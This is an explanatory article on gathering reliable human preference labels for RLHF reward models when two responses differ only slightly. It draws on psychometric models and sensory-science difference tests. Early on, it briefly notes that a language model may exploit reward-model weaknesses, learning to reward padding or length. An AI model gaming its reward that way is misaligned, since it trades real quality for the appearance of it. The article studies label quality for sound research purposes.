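# Collecting reliable human judgments when two AI responses differ only slightly

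## How reward models learn from comparisons, and why small differences cause trouble

A reward model gives each response from an AI system a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgments of which responses are better, then use the scores to train a language model or to select among its responses. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgments are comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This works well when one response is clearly worse. When the two are nearly alike, the picks become closer to random, but the reward model still learns from them.

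People who test food, sound and images professionally faced this problem long before language models existed. Their field, sensory science, has procedures designed for small differences, and some of them may also work for comparing AI responses.

### From a comparison to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A neural network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the agent learned to behave in ways that earned a high predicted reward. They asked for comparisons because, in some of their tasks, people found these easier to give than absolute scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to text, with about 65,000 comparisons between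 summaries of Reddit posts. For a language model the procedure runs like this:

1. The developer takes a prompt and samples two responses, preferably from the model in training or a close relative of it.
2. An annotator reads both and picks one. In a forced binary choice there is no tie and no "not sure" (psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice, or 2-AFC).
3. The developer takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and trains it until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. This is the reward model.
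4. The language model writes responses to many more prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty limits how far the language model can drift from its starting point.

The penalty is there because the reward model's scores only approximate human judgment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that without the penalty a language model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Training amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, including errors it learned from the labels.

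Some developers now avoid the problem by training only on prompts whose answers a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained this way, partly so that noise in a reward model could not dominate the training. No program can check tone, clarity or good judgment in the same way, so developers still use learned reward models for these qualities. One stage of the training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an openly available reward model, and *RRC* (2026) describes new ones trained on 40,500 labelled comparisons. AI feedback has replaced some human labels, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the proportion.

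Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the logistic function σ turns their difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Fitting the model means looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

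A comparison label doesn't record how much better A is, so the reward model has to infer this from how consistently people choose A. If 95 people in 100 choose A, the fitted difference is about 3; if 58 do, it is about 0.3. Inconsistent labels are therefore useful in principle, because they show that a pair is close. But many datasets hold only one label per pair, which can't show how often people would choose A, so the model has to estimate the difference from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

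### How close is close?

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take for a headache. Two responses give the same correct dose, interval between doses and daily maximum, in the same words. One also says that many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol and count towards the maximum. This caution is only one of the response's ten sentences, but the user needs it because someone with a cold could easily take both products, and an overdose can damage the liver.

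To say how hard this pair is to judge, it helps to have a model of the judge. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone supplied one in 1927. In a Thurstonian model each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around some average. The judge compares the two impressions of the moment and picks the stronger. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the general form:

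P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²))

μA and μB are the average impressions, sA and sB their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both impressions vary by the same amount, that amount can serve as the unit of measurement. The distance between the averages, in that unit, is d-prime (d′), and the formula shrinks to

P(choose the better) = Φ(d′/√2)

The √2 is there because a comparison involves two impressions, each with its own variation. The values below follow from the two formulas. The last column assumes that two annotators judge independently and have the same d′.

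| d′ | Chance of choosing the better response | Matching Bradley-Terry score difference | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.34 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.57 | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 1.15 | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.46 | 86% |

In the row for 0.3, annotators are right 58% of the time, yet two of them agree barely more often than chance. Agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to whether labels on such pairs contain any information. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites a published agreement rate of 63% for comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. A d′ of 1 on every pair would produce roughly that rate, although any real dataset mixes easy pairs with pairs where annotators are almost guessing.

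A related quantity is the just noticeable difference (JND), the difference at which people pick the right item in a stated share of trials, often 75%. By the formula above, 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. The name is a little misleading, because people still do better than chance below that point, though by less. The 58% accuracy at a d′ of 0.3, for example, comes from a difference about a third the size of a JND. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, warns that labels on very similar pairs can become noisy and expensive. The arithmetic supports this, since each label carries so little information that it takes many to establish which response is better.

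The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models make nearly the same predictions about choices between two items, because the logistic and normal curves they use differ mainly at the extremes. The Thurstonian model is useful because it separates the judge's impressions from the rule the judge applies to them. When the task changes, the rule changes but d′ can stay the same, so sensory scientists use d′ to compare different kinds of test.

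Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, treats the distance between the items and the ability of the judges as a single quantity. That seems right for annotation too, so d′ depends on the judge as well as on the two responses. A pharmacist who looks for this kind of warning might have a d′ of 2 or more on the paracetamol pair, while a tired annotator on the sixtieth comparison of the day might have 0.3. A close pair is two responses whose difference in quality is small *compared with the variation in people's judgments*, so a pair can stop being close when someone else judges it, or when the same person sees it more clearly. This definition ignores how important the difference is, so two responses can be a very close pair even if only one contains a sentence that prevents an overdose.

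### What can lie behind a 58–42 split

Suppose 100 annotators each judge the paracetamol pair once, and 58 choose the response with the caution. At least three explanations fit this result, and the remedy depends on which one is true.

**Random variation.** Perhaps every annotator would prefer the response with the caution if they noticed it, but each notices it only some of the time. Thurstone's model describes this situation. The errors fall on both sides, and with enough labels the fitted difference approaches the correct small value of 0.34. People can also misclick on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference is.

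Random variation in labels is harmful when there are few labels and the network is large. When two responses have equal scores, a wrong label moves the scores as far as a right one, and a large enough network can memorise which response won. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models do memorise such errors. It also reports that an automatic error finder flagged 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 320,000 comparisons. Some of those labels may be honest minority opinions rather than errors, because the program flags labels that look improbable.

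A split vote can reflect real disagreement. Suppose two answers to a question about a medicine's dose differ only in that one adds a caution. Of 100 annotators, 58 firmly want the caution and 42 firmly do not. The 42 might say that the user asked for a dose, that the packet already carries the warning, and that assistants bury their answers under caveats. All 100 would give the same answer again tomorrow. More labels would make the estimate of the vote share more precise, but that share depends on whom the developer hired. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response only one score, so it records a difference of about 0.32, the same as if every annotator leaned slightly towards the caution.

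*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a case in which 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of the same post. The split alone doesn't show whether the summaries were equally good or good in ways that appealed to different people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgments made under instructions, in a culture and under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. A developer who treats this difference as noise is deciding whose preferences the reward model should follow, and should at least be aware of that. One judgment per person isn't enough to distinguish disagreement from random variation, so the developer would have to ask some of the same people again.

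An artifact is a regular pattern in the judgments that comes from the procedure rather than the responses. For example, one response might include a caution that none of the annotators notice. They still have to choose, and 80% of them pick the response on the left. If the interface happens to put the response with the caution on the left 63 times out of 100, that response gets about 58 of the 100 votes (0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 37 ≈ 58) because of its position.

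A preference for the left-hand response is fairly harmless once the developer randomises the order, because it then becomes ordinary noise. A reward model usually scores each response by itself, so it cannot learn a preference for one side. Biases towards features of the text are worse because the model can learn them. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including a preference for longer responses, for certain formatting and for whatever the opening words suggest. Some of these are partly real preferences. But an annotator who is short of time and takes length for thoroughness will choose the response with the caution because it is longer. The label is correct, but the reward model may learn from it to reward padding. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, warned that its models had an incentive to exploit idiosyncrasies of the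 labelling process. The problem is worst in close pairs, where the real difference is so small that even a weak habit can decide the annotator's choice.

### Two questions that sensory scientists keep apart

Sensory science measures how people respond to products through their senses, using two groups of methods. Analytical tests measure whether people can tell products apart and, if so, in what respect. Affective, or hedonic, tests determine which product people like. A juice maker who switches to a cheaper sweetener wants to know both whether anyone can taste the change and whether customers mind. A preference test alone is a poor way to find out whether people can taste the change, because an even split may mean that nobody tasted a difference, or that half the customers love the new version and half hate it.

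Sensory science traditionally uses different people for analytical and affective tests. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, call this division one of the field's "central dogmas". For analytical tests, companies select people with keen senses and train them to set aside their own preferences. For affective tests, they recruit ordinary consumers, since a panel of about ten trained tasters cannot represent a market. *Example food*, a short account of sensory methods, recommends 20 to 30 people for a test of difference and about 12 for a detailed description, provided that each person repeats the judgments.

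Ares and Varela themselves doubt the dogma that analytical tasks need trained panels. They cite studies in which consumers did these tasks about as well as trained panels, sometimes after a short introduction, and they report that trained tasters do no better than consumers on products outside their training. Their criticism concerns *who* may answer an analytical question, so it doesn't weaken the case for asking that question separately.

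*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) tested separately whether listeners could hear a difference between speech recordings and which recording they preferred. The study compared the output of several programs that remove background noise, both with each other and with clean recordings. In one block of trials, 92 volunteers heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. In another block, they heard two clips and said which they would rather listen to, or that they had no preference. They found the odd clip 70% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, and expressed a preference in 68% of the preference trials. But the two results did not match pair by pair. Listeners could tell the output of one program, MambAttention, from the clean recordings, yet on average they liked the two equally. A forced binary choice on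 that pair would presumably have come out near 50–50, just as it would for two copies of the same clip. The listeners used their own equipment at home and each pair of systems had its own set of sentences, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that listeners can hear a difference without preferring either side on average.

Reward-model annotation usually combines both questions. To answer "Which response is better?", the annotator must find the differences, judge how much each matters, and weigh them together. Christensen explains that the sensory version of a two-alternative forced choice is narrower because it names the attribute in advance, for instance "which is sweeter?", so there is a right answer. He also notes that d′ cannot fall below zero in such a test, but can in a preference test because people may prefer the other product.

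Preference datasets can also mix labelers who apply a given standard with labelers who report their own preferences. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post, trained their labelers to match the researchers' judgments and monitored them throughout, much as one would run an analytical panel. But they then asked which summary was best, and the answer also depends on how the labeler weighs brevity against coverage. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert leaves open whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. For most datasets nobody can tell, because the label looks the same either way.

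The single question is defensible because a reward model is supposed to reflect what people value overall, and a difference that annotators can detect but do not care about is of no use to it. On many pairs, asking twice would only double the cost. This defence does not cover the paracetamol pair, where annotators would care about the difference but fail to see it. An analytical step, even just asking what differs between the two responses, might turn a nearly random choice into a confident label. It would also take more of the annotator's time, so the same money would buy fewer pairs. The choice at each step in collecting judgments on close pairs, from wording the task to dividing the budget, therefore depends on whether the sensory scientist's procedure would give the reward model a better signal than forced binary choice, and at what cost.

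## Measuring how reliable the labels on close pairs are

A developer who suspects that the labels on close pairs are poor can check this before changing anything. The audit has three parts:

1. Show annotators some pairs that they judged several days earlier, with the old answer hidden and the two responses in the opposite order. The share of cases in which a person picks the same response again is the test-retest reliability.
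2. Give the same pairs to several people and count how often two of them agree.
3. Ask for preference strength ("slightly better" or "much better") along with each choice, and work out both rates separately for each strength.

Unless the results are split by strength of preference, easy pairs dominate the averages and hide how reliable the labels on close pairs are. The close pairs aren't known in advance, but annotators' "slightly better" ratings are an easy, if imperfect, way to find them.

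Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that questions whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in another session. This costs little. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one annotator's consistency. That seems optimistic, because if an annotator makes the same choice on 15 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their true consistency rate runs from about 53% to 89%. Several hundred repeats pooled across annotators give a usable average.

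### The same person, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small test of this kind. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history. For each question, a language model wrote two responses, one with access to nine stored facts about the participant and one without. Participants chose the response they would rather receive and said whether it was "much" or "slightly" better, or they rated the two "about the same". Ten of the 87 participants came back three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

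| First answer | Same side after three days | Rate | 95% interval | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% | 0.71 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% | 0.80 |

The counts and rates come from the study, and the intervals (by Wilson's method) and the last column are calculated from them. Stronger preferences look more repeatable, but the 15-point gap has an interval of roughly −6 to +36 points, so there may be no difference. That interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 75 judgments as independent when only ten people made them. An audit would need about 150 repeats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and more if a few people supply most of the repeats.

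These pairs were not especially close, either. A language model had ranked 100 candidate pairs per participant by how much the stored facts made the responses differ, and the researchers kept the top 15. Some of these pairs may still have been close in quality, since two responses can differ a lot in content and be about equally good. But a pair like the two paracetamol answers, which share nine sentences out of ten, would probably not have been selected, and people might repeat their choices on it even less often.

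The last column of the table comes from a simple model. Suppose a person leans towards one response and picks it with probability p each time, independently of what they picked before. They repeat themselves either by picking it twice or by picking the other one twice:

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat rate of 58.6% gives a p of about 0.71, and 73.9% gives about 0.85. In the Thurstonian model, these correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.8 and 1.4. Single labels are more reliable than the repeat rates suggest, because a repeat rate includes the errors of two sessions. The repeat rates are uncertain, so p is too. For "slightly better", p could be anywhere from 0.5 (pure guessing) to 0.85.

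This calculation assumes that all pairs in a group are equally hard. The "slightly" rate would be the same if people always preferred the same response on 17% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. A third session would not distinguish these two cases, since all three answers would match about 38% of the time in both. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to collect more labels. Extra labels will gradually show which response each person favours if p is 0.71 on every pair, but if people are flipping a coin on most pairs, extra labels on those pairs will only confirm that they have no preference.

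It also affects how to judge a reward model. The researchers trained one to predict the "much better" choices, and they describe its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But the repeat rate may not be the ceiling on accuracy. A model that always predicted the response a participant leans toward would be right as often as the participant chooses that response, which is 85% of the time if all pairs are equally hard. The ceiling falls to 74% only in the version where participants have settled preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

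Some of the second answers counted as failures to repeat may have been ties. All 75 first answers named a winner, but participants could say "about the same" the second time. The study does not report how many did, but 18% of judgments in its main data were ties. If the same share applied to the repeats, about 5 of the 29 second answers in the "slightly" group were ties, and 17 of the other 24 (71%) named the same response as before. Among answers that pick a side, p would then be 0.82 rather than 0.71. In the "much" group, 8 ties would leave 38 answers, 34 of which named the same response, and p would rise from 0.85 to 0.94.

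Allowing ties also lowers the chance level. Someone with no preference who calls 18% of pairs a tie will pick the original side only 41% of the time, so 58.6% would be further above chance than if chance were 50%. In a forced binary choice, perhaps half of the five ties would have gone to the original side, for a repeat rate of about 67%. An audit should therefore count repeats, reversals and ties separately, especially since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" is a much smaller change of mind than switching sides.

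### Whether strength predicts what other people choose

If "much better" marks a clearer pair, it should also predict the choice of somebody else. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA with several judgments per pair. They set one annotator's judgment aside and looked at the others. If the others all preferred the same response, they averaged the stated strengths (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better", 3 for "much better") and checked whether the held-out annotator had chosen that response too. They repeated this for every annotator on every pair, with these results:

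| Average strength of the others | Held-out votes | Held-out annotator agrees | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% | 95.65–96.95% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100.00% | 99.79–100.00% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100.00% | 99.81–100.00% |

The gap between high and low is 3.65 points, with an interval of 2.98 to 4.32, and a larger portion of the dataset gave a similar gap of 4.2 points. This result, based on more than 7,000 votes, looks far more reliable than one based on 75 repeats from ten people. But human annotators don't always agree on which chatbot response is better, and the way NVIDIA cleaned the data explains why.

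In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, so they could not declare a tie. To clean the data, the researchers kept only the three judgments that agreed most, then dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. They therefore kept pairs whose three judgments ranged from "slightly better" for A (−1) to "slightly better" for B (+1), but dropped those that ranged from "better" for A (−2) to "slightly better" for B, a span of three points.

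Opposite votes can therefore remain in the dataset only when all three annotators said "slightly". In the middle and high groups, at least one of the other annotators said "better" or "much better", so NVIDIA would already have removed any pair on which the held-out annotator disagreed, and agreement could only be 100%. The low group's 118 dissenting votes must all come from pairs with three "slightly" judgments. The test can't show whether strong preferences are more reproducible, because the cleaning had removed the cases that would count against this. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% rates don't imply universal agreement and that strength labels aren't calibrated probabilities, but neither caution addresses this more basic problem.

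The same cleaning inflates the published agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes larger disagreements more heavily; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For an earlier dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes low initial agreement and the removal of about half of all annotations. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the individual judgments from before such filtering and found a weighted kappa of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for another dataset, MultiPref. The annotators and rating scales differ between these datasets, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but a developer should run the audit on raw labels. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual judgments, including four per pair for MultiPref with the strength of each preference,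 so anyone could repeat the held-out test on data that has not been filtered for strong disagreements.

Labels such as "slightly better" can also mean different things to different groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor mostly rated one response "better", while those from a second vendor, who judged the multilingual pairs, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer. An audit should therefore compare "slightly better" labels with "much better" labels within one group of annotators.

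### Telling noise from lasting disagreement

Repeated judgments can also show whether a vote is split because annotators change their own answers or because they consistently disagree with each other. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from survey research that separates these causes. It divides the error in a label into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and factors that vary between occasions, such as tiredness. It also allows for tasks on which different people have different right answers.

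Take the 58–42 split on the paracetamol pair. If every annotator picks the caution with probability 0.58, two different annotators agree 51% of the time, and one annotator asked twice repeats their choice 51% of the time. If 58 people always want the caution and 42 never do, two different annotators still agree 51% of the time, but everyone repeats their own choice. Agreement between people is the same in both cases, and only the repeat rate tells them apart. In general, for any one pair,

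repeat rate − agreement between people = 2 × Var(p)

where p is now each person's own chance of picking the caution, and Var(p) measures how much that chance differs from person to person. If everybody leans the same way to the same degree, the variance is zero and the two rates match.

Real results will fall in between. If the repeat rate is 75%, people contradict themselves in 25% of cases and each other in 49%, so passing variation accounts for about half of the disagreement. Collecting more labels or making the difference easier to see may help with passing variation, but not with settled disagreement. If the repeat and agreement rates are both already high on "slightly better" pairs, forced binary choice is working and there is little reason to pay for a more elaborate method.

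The comparison requires the same people to judge the same pairs twice, which neither the memory study nor the HelpSteer3 test had them do. Participants in the memory study each judged answers to their own questions, so no two people saw the same pair, and the HelpSteer3 data contain no repeats. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closer, but its annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, not which was better. When they repeated ratings after a long delay and with the order reversed, every new rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Agreement between people was only modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators seem to have been more consistent with themselves than with one another, but the difference may be smaller than it appears, because "within one point"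 is a lenient standard on a five-point scale and alpha is a stricter one.

Zhang and colleagues approached the same question by reading the pairs. They developed a list of ten causes of disagreement on 100 contested pairs from each of their two datasets, then three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were these:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
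|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred these causes from the texts without going back to the annotators. A difference in length between two responses doesn't show that annotators have a lasting preference for long or short answers. The same person might want detail one day and brevity another, and only asking them to judge the same pair again would reveal this. The sample also left out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference, the pairs most likely to be close. The study is therefore better evidence about strong disagreements than about the small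 differences that cause the most trouble for a reward model.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Both explanations of a split vote, that annotators waver or that they fall into settled camps, assume that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording or context can change the answer.

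Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, by searching for cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference that would explain the change, and another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced on one day and evasive on another.

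On a close pair, someone might pick A over B three times out of four because they weigh clarity against completeness a little differently each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable, since the Bradley-Terry model assumes this kind of variation. When someone has no view and clicks A anyway, the label carries no information about values. Enough truly random clicks will at least train the reward model to score the two responses equally, but clicks that follow length or position will train it on a false preference.

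Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. They then drew five raters at a time and recorded whether the majority rated a request above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out.

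There are good reasons not to apply the 18.6% figure to preference data. The paper's appendix reports 17 flips when only the consistent half of raters votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The headline figure seems to add the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Ordinary filtering, which keeps only the consistent raters, would account for just the 17 flips, or 11%. The inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. It does not measure whether people give the same answer when asked again, and someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will look inconsistent. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a majority of five flips easily.

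Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the PRISM cases by judgment, since nobody can observe whether a person had a preference. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to rest on stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model. They make a good case for testing whether a preference exists, but they don't establish how often annotators lack one when they compare two similar responses.

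### When consistent answers mislead

A high repeat rate can overstate reliability, because an annotator may remember the pair and repeat the old answer to avoid contradicting themselves. Waiting several days and showing many other items in between makes this less likely, though annotators may still remember a memorable prompt.

Habits are harder to rule out. Someone who always picks the left-hand response will have a perfect repeat rate if the order stays the same and a rate of zero if the second session reverses it, so the audit should reverse it. Reversing the order doesn't expose a habit that depends on the text. An annotator who skims both paracetamol answers, misses the caution and picks the shorter one may do the same a week later. The audit will then record a stable preference for the answer without the caution, even though the annotator never noticed the caution. Identical pairs,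 which show the same response twice, can reveal a habit of choosing by position but not by length, because both copies are equally long.

Annotators can also apply different standards consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three may make the same choices when asked again. In the audit, this will look like lasting disagreement about the responses, but the annotators disagree about what "helpful" means, and clearer instructions might remove much of that disagreement. To find this out, the developer has to ask annotators how they understood the criterion and what decided their choice, on at least a sample of pairs. Their explanations aren't fully reliable, since people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.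 Asking annotators first what differs between the responses is a more direct check, because someone who can't name the difference was not weighing it, however consistently they choose.

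## Testing whether people can tell two outputs apart

Asking annotators what differs between two responses is an informal version of the difference test, which sensory scientists use routinely. In a difference test, judges try to tell two products apart without saying which they like. The tester knows which product each sample came from, so each answer is right or wrong. Preference labels have no such answer key, so developers mostly have to check them against other labels.

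When two products are one d′ apart, judges answer correctly 76% of the time in one test and 42% in another that looks similar. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain that such percentages are hard to compare because the tests have different chance rates. Converting them to d′ solves this but requires a formula for each test and an assumption about how the judge reaches an answer.

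### What the judge does

Take the juice maker with the cheaper sweetener, and suppose that the new recipe tastes slightly sweeter than the old one.

In a triangle test the judge gets three cups, two of one recipe and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. Guessing gives one right answer in three. The standard model assumes that the judge looks for the two cups that taste most alike and names the third. The answer is right when the impressions from the two matching cups lie closer to each other than either lies to the odd cup. Christensen gives the probability as

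P(correct) = 2 ∫₀^∞ [Φ(−z√3 + d′√(2/3)) + Φ(−z√3 − d′√(2/3))] φ(z) dz

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is again the cumulative distribution. The variable z measures the gap between the two matching cups, and the two terms are the chances that the odd cup lands far enough above or below them. The more the matching cups happen to differ in taste, the more the odd one has to stand out.

In a duo-trio test the judge first tastes a labelled reference, then two unlabelled cups, and says which of the two matches it. Guessing is right half the time. The judge picks the cup that tastes closer to the reference, and Christensen's formula rearranges to

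P(correct) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p = Φ(d′/√2) and q = Φ(d′/√6)

In a duo-trio test, a judge tastes a reference and then picks which of two cups matches it. If the two cups differ in sweetness, the sweeter recipe tastes sweeter with probability p, and the reference's perceived sweetness falls on the correct side of the midpoint between the two cups with probability q. The judge answers correctly with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The second product is included because a judge who makes both errors still picks the matching cup. The standards organisation ASTM (2018) describes the duo-trio test as less efficient than the triangle test but easier for the judges.

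A tetrad test uses four cups, two of each recipe, and the judge sorts them into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, so the chance rate is one third. If only sweetness varies, the judge puts the two sweetest cups together and the two least sweet together. This is right when both cups of one recipe taste sweeter than both cups of the other. Bi and Kuesten, in *Supplementary Materials*, to a paper on measuring d′, provide code that uses this formula:

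P(correct) = 1 − 2 ∫ φ(x) [2Φ(x)Φ(x − d′) − Φ(x − d′)²] dx

The integral runs over all values of x.

The same-different test has no fixed chance rate. The judge gets two cups, which may or may not come from the same recipe, and calls them "same" or "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony compare the judge's rule to a yardstick of length τ (tau): if the two impressions differ by more than τ, the judge answers "different". This gives two formulas:

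P("different" for two cups of one recipe) = 2[1 − Φ(τ/√2)]

P("different" for one cup of each) = 1 − Φ((τ − d′)/√2) + Φ((−τ − d′)/√2)

The rate at which judges call matching pairs "different" depends only on τ, so the tester estimates τ from those pairs and then uses it to find d′. In an example from Bi and Kuesten, judges answer "different" for 79 of 100 differing pairs and 73 of 100 matching pairs, which gives a d′ of 1.02. With a higher τ of 1.5, the same judges would answer "different" for about 40% of the differing pairs and 29% of the matching ones. The estimate of d′ is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.52 after 200 judgments, whereas 100 judgments in a two-alternative forced choice would give 0.19. Raising τ to 1.5 would reduce the error only to about 0.33.

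The remaining tests name the quality in advance. In 2-AFC the judge gets one cup of each recipe and picks the sweeter, with a chance rate of one half. In 3-AFC there are three cups, two of them from the less sweet recipe, and the judge picks the sweetest, with a chance rate of one third. The rule is simply to choose the strongest impression. For 2-AFC this gives the familiar Φ(d′/√2), and for 3-AFC

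P(correct) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz

In the 3-AFC formula, z is how sweet the cup from the sweeter recipe tastes, and Φ(z)² is the chance that both other cups taste less sweet.

In a 2-AFC with reminder, judges taste a reference cup, always of the same recipe, and then one cup of each of the two recipes. *Variants of A Not-A and 2AFC tests* (2009) notes that this procedure is the same as a duo-trio with a constant reference, but that judges can reach an answer in more than one way. Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman showed that judges who use the direction of the difference do as well as in an ordinary 2-AFC, and that judges who only compare each cup's distance from the reference do worse. At a d′ of 1, the first strategy gives 76% right answers and the second gives 58% from the same cups.

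A reminder could be useful when nobody can put the difference into words. *Investigation Of Test Performance Over Repeated Sessions Using Signal Detection Theory* (van Hout, Hautus and Lee, 2011) compared 2-AFC tests, with and without a reminder, to an "A–not A" test, in which the judge tastes one sample at a time and says whether it is the familiar product. Neither 2-AFC test named a quality to judge. In early sessions, experienced judges had a higher d′ in both 2-AFC tests than in the A–not A test. Their performance settled after two sessions in the 2-AFC tests but was still improving after six in the A–not A test.

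### Why it helps to name the quality

Suppose a judge tastes two cups of the old recipe, with sweetness impressions of 4.0 and 5.2, and one cup of the new recipe, with an impression of 5.9. Asked for the sweetest cup, the judge correctly picks the new recipe, but asked for the odd one out, the same judge wrongly picks the cup at 4.0, because 5.2 and 5.9 are closest together. Christensen calls the first strategy "skimming" and the second "comparison of distances", and considers skimming more effective.

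This accounts for a puzzle that the statistician N. T. Gridgeman raised in 1970. Some judges seemed unable to tell products apart in a triangle test, yet did much better with the same samples when they had to pick the strongest. Sensory scientists call this the paradox of the discriminatory nondiscriminators. The sensory scientist Jan Frijters explained it by the difference between the two tasks, according to his *Obituary*.

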